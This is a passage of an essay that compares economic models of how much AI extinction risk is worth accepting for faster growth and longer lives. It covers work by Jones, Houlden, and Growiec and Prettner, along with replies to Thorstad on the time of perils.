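*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, objects that introducing superintelligence is a transition risk, which may not recur in later centuries. It adds that we do not know the risk in later centuries, and that this uncertainty makes a long future much more likely than a constant risk would suggest. At a constant 0.1 percent a year, humanity has less than a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving 10,000 years. If the true rate is equally likely to be 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent, the chance rises to about 18 percent.

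The reply gives a 5 or 10 percent chance that something will make humanity permanently safe. If the chance is 5 percent and that safety lasts a billion years, reducing this century's extinction risk by one percentage point is worth about 500,000 years of human existence. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues more generally that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that humanity will never get extinction risk close to zero, which is hard to justify. A commenter on *existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* expects lower risk because, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, richer people would spend more on safety.

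None of these critics has shown how likely permanent safety is, and the delay worth accepting depends heavily on that probability. If it is 1 in 100,000 instead of 5 percent, the same one-percentage-point reduction in extinction risk is worth a delay of only 100 years.

Thorstad has replied that uncertainty about the time of perils might still reduce the value of preventing extinction by, say, three to ten orders of magnitude. That would cut Bostrom's ten million years to between 10,000 years and about nine hours of delay for each percentage point reduction in extinction risk.

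## Weighing growth and longer lives against extinction risk in economic models

Most of the calculations so far measure the future in lives or years of life. But delaying AI could also keep people poorer, and critics of delay often mention lost growth alongside lost lives. To decide how much extinction risk is worth accepting for faster growth, economists need to measure income and survival on a common scale.

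Charles Jones's model of research predicts that an economy slowly catches up after a delay. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks when society should continue or stop developing AI that raises living standards but might kill everyone. His 2023 working paper of the same name sets out two models of this choice.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the first model, consumption per person grows at a rate g while AI is running, and each year of use carries a chance δ of extinction. If society runs the AI for T years, consumption rises from c₀ to c₀ × e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). Survivors then consume the same amount every year. For simplicity, all the growth and risk occur as soon as society chooses T.

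Another year of use is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The left side is the expected loss of life, and the right side is the gain in consumption. Society should therefore stop when a year of life is worth g/δ years of consumption.

American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's remaining life at around $10 million. Spread over 40 more years, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times average annual consumption of $40,000. If AI makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 percent, society should keep running AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value.

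Economists call this the curvature of *utility*, a score for how well off someone is. They measure it with a coefficient of risk aversion, since people who get little from extra money will not risk much to obtain it. With a coefficient of 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount. With a coefficient of 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before. In that case, if death is scored at 0 and average American life today at 6, doubling consumption raises the score to 6.5, doubling it again raises it to 6.75, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

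As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, life becomes more valuable as people get richer. With logarithmic utility its value rises so slowly that consumption must grow 55-fold before a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With risk aversion of 2, an increase of 57 percent is enough. Jones gets these results for growth of 10 percent a year:

| Risk aversion | Years of use at 1% yearly risk | Increase in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Years of use at 2% yearly risk |
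|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | None |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | None |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | None |

At a yearly risk of 2 percent, g/δ is 5. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption, which is more than 5, so society should stop at once, whatever the curvature. With logarithmic utility, doubling the yearly risk from 1 to 2 percent changes the best policy from forty years of use to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures, and nobody can currently tell the two risks apart. The logarithmic model therefore gives little practical guidance, even though people are most likely to remember its one-in-three gamble.

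Jones points out that poor people should be more willing to gamble than rich people. For example, with risk aversion of 2 and a yearly extinction risk of 2 percent, someone with average American consumption would not run the AI at all. Someone with half as much would run it for more than five years, because a year of their life is worth only 2.5 years of their own consumption. This assumes that the growth reaches them. Since everyone faces the same extinction risk, a decision that suits the poor could be bad for the rich, or vice versa.

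### Longer lives

In Jones's second model, society faces a one-time risk of extinction when it introduces AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10 percent a year or becomes infinite immediately, and the death rate may fall by half. Jones calculates the highest extinction risk at which using AI is better than never using it.

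The table gives his results for an effective discount rate of 1 percent, before accounting for deaths. The column for longer lives alone applies his formula to a case he does not report, in which the death rate halves but growth stays at 2 percent.

| Risk aversion | 10 percent growth | Infinite consumption | Longer lives alone | 10 percent growth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 28% | 57% |
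| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 26% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 25% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2 or 3, even infinite consumption is worth only a small extinction risk, because utility has an upper limit and people who are already well off are close to it. Halving the death rate is worth a risk of about one in four. Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Both can be measured in years of life, which a person gains by avoiding cancer and would lose to extinction, so comparing them doesn't require converting consumption into survival.

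The figure of one in four depends mostly on how many years people can expect to live. With a discount rate of 1 percent and a death rate of 1 percent, a person can expect the equivalent of 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to about 67. Accepting a risk of losing everything to gain the longer life is therefore worthwhile if that risk is below 25 percent. If lifespans instead rise from 40 to 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's example, the same discount rate gives a maximum acceptable risk of 69 percent.

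In rich countries, the growth lost to delay can by itself justify an extinction risk of a few percent at most, unless extra consumption keeps its value unusually well as people get richer. The years of life lost to delay can justify a much larger risk. A critic of delay who wants to show that society should accept a high risk from AI therefore has to argue that AI would cure diseases or slow ageing, and that nothing safer would do so.

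But the models may set the ceiling on utility too low. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that summarises and extends them, Tom Houlden relays Philip Trammell's objection that someone with unlimited money can live better today than a thousand years ago, because they can buy medicines and electronics that did not exist then. New products may therefore raise the ceiling. If AI raised it by a tenth, the highest extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption, at risk aversion of 2, would rise from 7 percent to about 16. This is another reason to think Romer's missing goods matter more than a slower supply of existing ones.

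### Giving later generations more weight

Jones also lowers the discount rate so that later generations count for much more. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable extinction risk falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent at risk aversion of 2, and from 2.6 to 0.9 percent at 3. This fits the impersonal view, since extinction now destroys more of what matters.

If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk instead rises to about 91 percent in both cases. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow half a percentage point faster forever. After 500 years, there would be about 12 times as many people as without AI. With very little discounting, these extra people outweigh nearly everything else.

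He offers a simpler example to show that the result does not depend on endless population growth. If the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, the population eventually doubles. Someone who adds up welfare without discounting would then accept an extinction risk of up to 50 percent.

Both examples assume that longer lives do not reduce births. If the Earth could support only a fixed number of people, and each person who lived twice as long took the place of someone not yet born, the total years lived would stay the same. Longer lives would still be good for those who had them, but if only total years matter, they would no longer justify a large risk.

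The 50 percent limit also comes from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If waiting a century would make the technology safe, people in every later century could still live longer, and the loss from waiting would be small compared with a long future. Jones's result therefore does not undermine Bostrom's argument for putting safety first, as long as the delay ends.

### When to use AI

Jones's first model determines how much AI to use and his second determines whether to use it, but neither determines when. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI until safety work can no longer reduce the risk, and that his calculations would apply from then on.

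Houlden's first model makes the simplifying assumption that consumption stops growing when the AI is switched off. He begins by correcting this, adding ordinary growth of 2 percent a year and letting the extinction risk build up over time. With almost logarithmic utility and a yearly risk of 1 percent, the best period of AI use falls from 37 years to 15. Only growth above the ordinary rate now counts as a benefit of AI, and extinction would also end the ordinary growth.

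He then considers a six-month pause, after which AI makes consumption grow by 30 percent a year. He assumes that safety work during the pause cuts the yearly extinction risk from 1 percent to 0.95 or 0.9 percent. In his examples, the pause is worthwhile only if extra consumption keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 percent. Otherwise, people lose more by waiting for growth than they gain in safety. In the best case, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 percent.

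Houlden also looked for the best pause length when the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 percent for each year of waiting. His original table showed no pause at all in many cases. In August 2025, he reported that his code had mistakenly found the best option among similar ones instead of the best overall. A short pause can be worse than none even when a long one is better, so such a search can miss the long one. With the corrected code, pauses are worthwhile in some further cases, so the original table is not reliable evidence that pauses rarely help.

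Jones's second model can be adapted to the same question. Suppose the one-off extinction risk is 10 percent and falls by a tenth of its value each year, consumption keeps growing at 2 percent during the wait, and risk aversion is 2. If AI brings only 10 percent growth, society should wait about 22 years, until the risk is down to 1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, society should wait about six and a half years, until the risk is about 5 percent.

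As in Bostrom's models, a risk can be too high to justify using AI now even if it is far below the limit for using AI at all (29 percent in the second case).

### Paying for safety instead of waiting

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. Safety research may reduce the danger without postponing the benefits, so funding it is an alternative to delay, as well as a way to use a delay productively.

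If an American life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. How much society should actually spend also depends on whether the spending works. Jones derives the rule

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V

where s is the share of income spent on safety, η is the percentage fall in extinction risk from spending 1 percent more, δ is the remaining risk, and V is the value of the rest of a person's life in years of consumption. With η at 0.01, δ at 1 percent and V at 180, society should spend about 1.8 percent of its income.

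His main example is more optimistic about safety work. It assumes a 1 percent extinction risk that comes after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the ten years, even though the calculation gives no weight to future generations.

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. In slides from July 2025, he reports that the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1 percent, but is zero in a third of the simulations because the danger is too small or the spending does too little. Giving modest weight to future people raises the average to 18.4 percent. Letting the initial risk range up to 10 percent instead of 2 percent, without that added weight, raises it to 20.7 percent.

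These averages depend on the ranges he chose. Among his closing questions, he asks what evidence exists on how well such spending works, which is what a government would most need to know. He compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans limited economic activity and gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. This shows that people will accept large losses to avoid death, though he grants that there is little sense that the amount was right.

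The case for a delay depends largely on whether safety research lacks money or time. If more computers and staff would let researchers solve the safety problem next year, society should pay for them before giving up a year of cures. But extra money alone may achieve little if researchers need to study systems that do not yet exist, or to watch how people use them. A pause may also achieve little without research, which is why Houlden says it should come with investment in safety.

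### Much stricter limits

*The Economics of p(doom)*, by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, reaches a far more cautious conclusion than Jones. In the April 2026 version, AI takes over the main economic decisions and raises yearly growth from 1.75 to 30 percent. With a discount rate of 3 percent and risk aversion of 1.5, they find that society should accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28 percent. With logarithmic utility, the limit is 45 percent.

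Growiec and Prettner's caution comes mostly from the high value they give to life. They set the utility of bare subsistence equal to that of death, and their tables imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. At risk aversion of 1.5, these assumptions make a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's models. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, one more year would be worth about $17 million, more than American regulators usually assume for an entire life. Replacing 430 with six, with everything else unchanged, raises the limit on extinction risk from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

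Growiec and Prettner also leave longer lives out of their main calculation, although they agree that lower mortality would strengthen the case for AI. Their figure of 0.28 percent is therefore weak evidence that society should reject almost any risk. Their work does confirm that the acceptable risk depends heavily on the curvature of the utility function, since moving from logarithmic utility to risk aversion of 1.5 cuts that risk sharply with either value of life.

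They also give reasons for caution that do not depend on this value. A population can replace individuals who die, so humanity may reasonably be more careful about extinction risk than people are about their own deaths. Jones acknowledges that his model, like Bostrom's, ignores this difference. Growiec and Prettner add that a few political leaders and company heads will probably make the decision, and that such people seem unusually willing to take risks. If they followed their own preferences, they might accept a gamble that most people would refuse.

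A discount rate of 3 percent implies that, with risk aversion of 1.5, society should accept AI that is certain to cause extinction, provided this happens at least 196 years after AI takes over. With logarithmic utility, 42 years is enough. The people who would have lived afterwards count for so little at this rate that a few decades of rapid growth outweigh them. Anyone who finds this unacceptable has reason to distrust the same rate when it makes a short delay look like a large loss.

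Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much society should pay for safety if nobody can stop AI. With logarithmic utility, it should give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year forever to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. At 30 percent growth, this would leave people only about seven years behind where they would otherwise have been, so the sacrifice is less extreme than it sounds.

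Under their assumptions with logarithmic utility, removing the 10 percent risk entirely would be worth a delay of about eight years, or six years if a year of life is worth six years of consumption. With risk aversion of 1.5 and that lower value of life, the acceptable delay is about 26 years. It would be shorter if AI also made people live longer.
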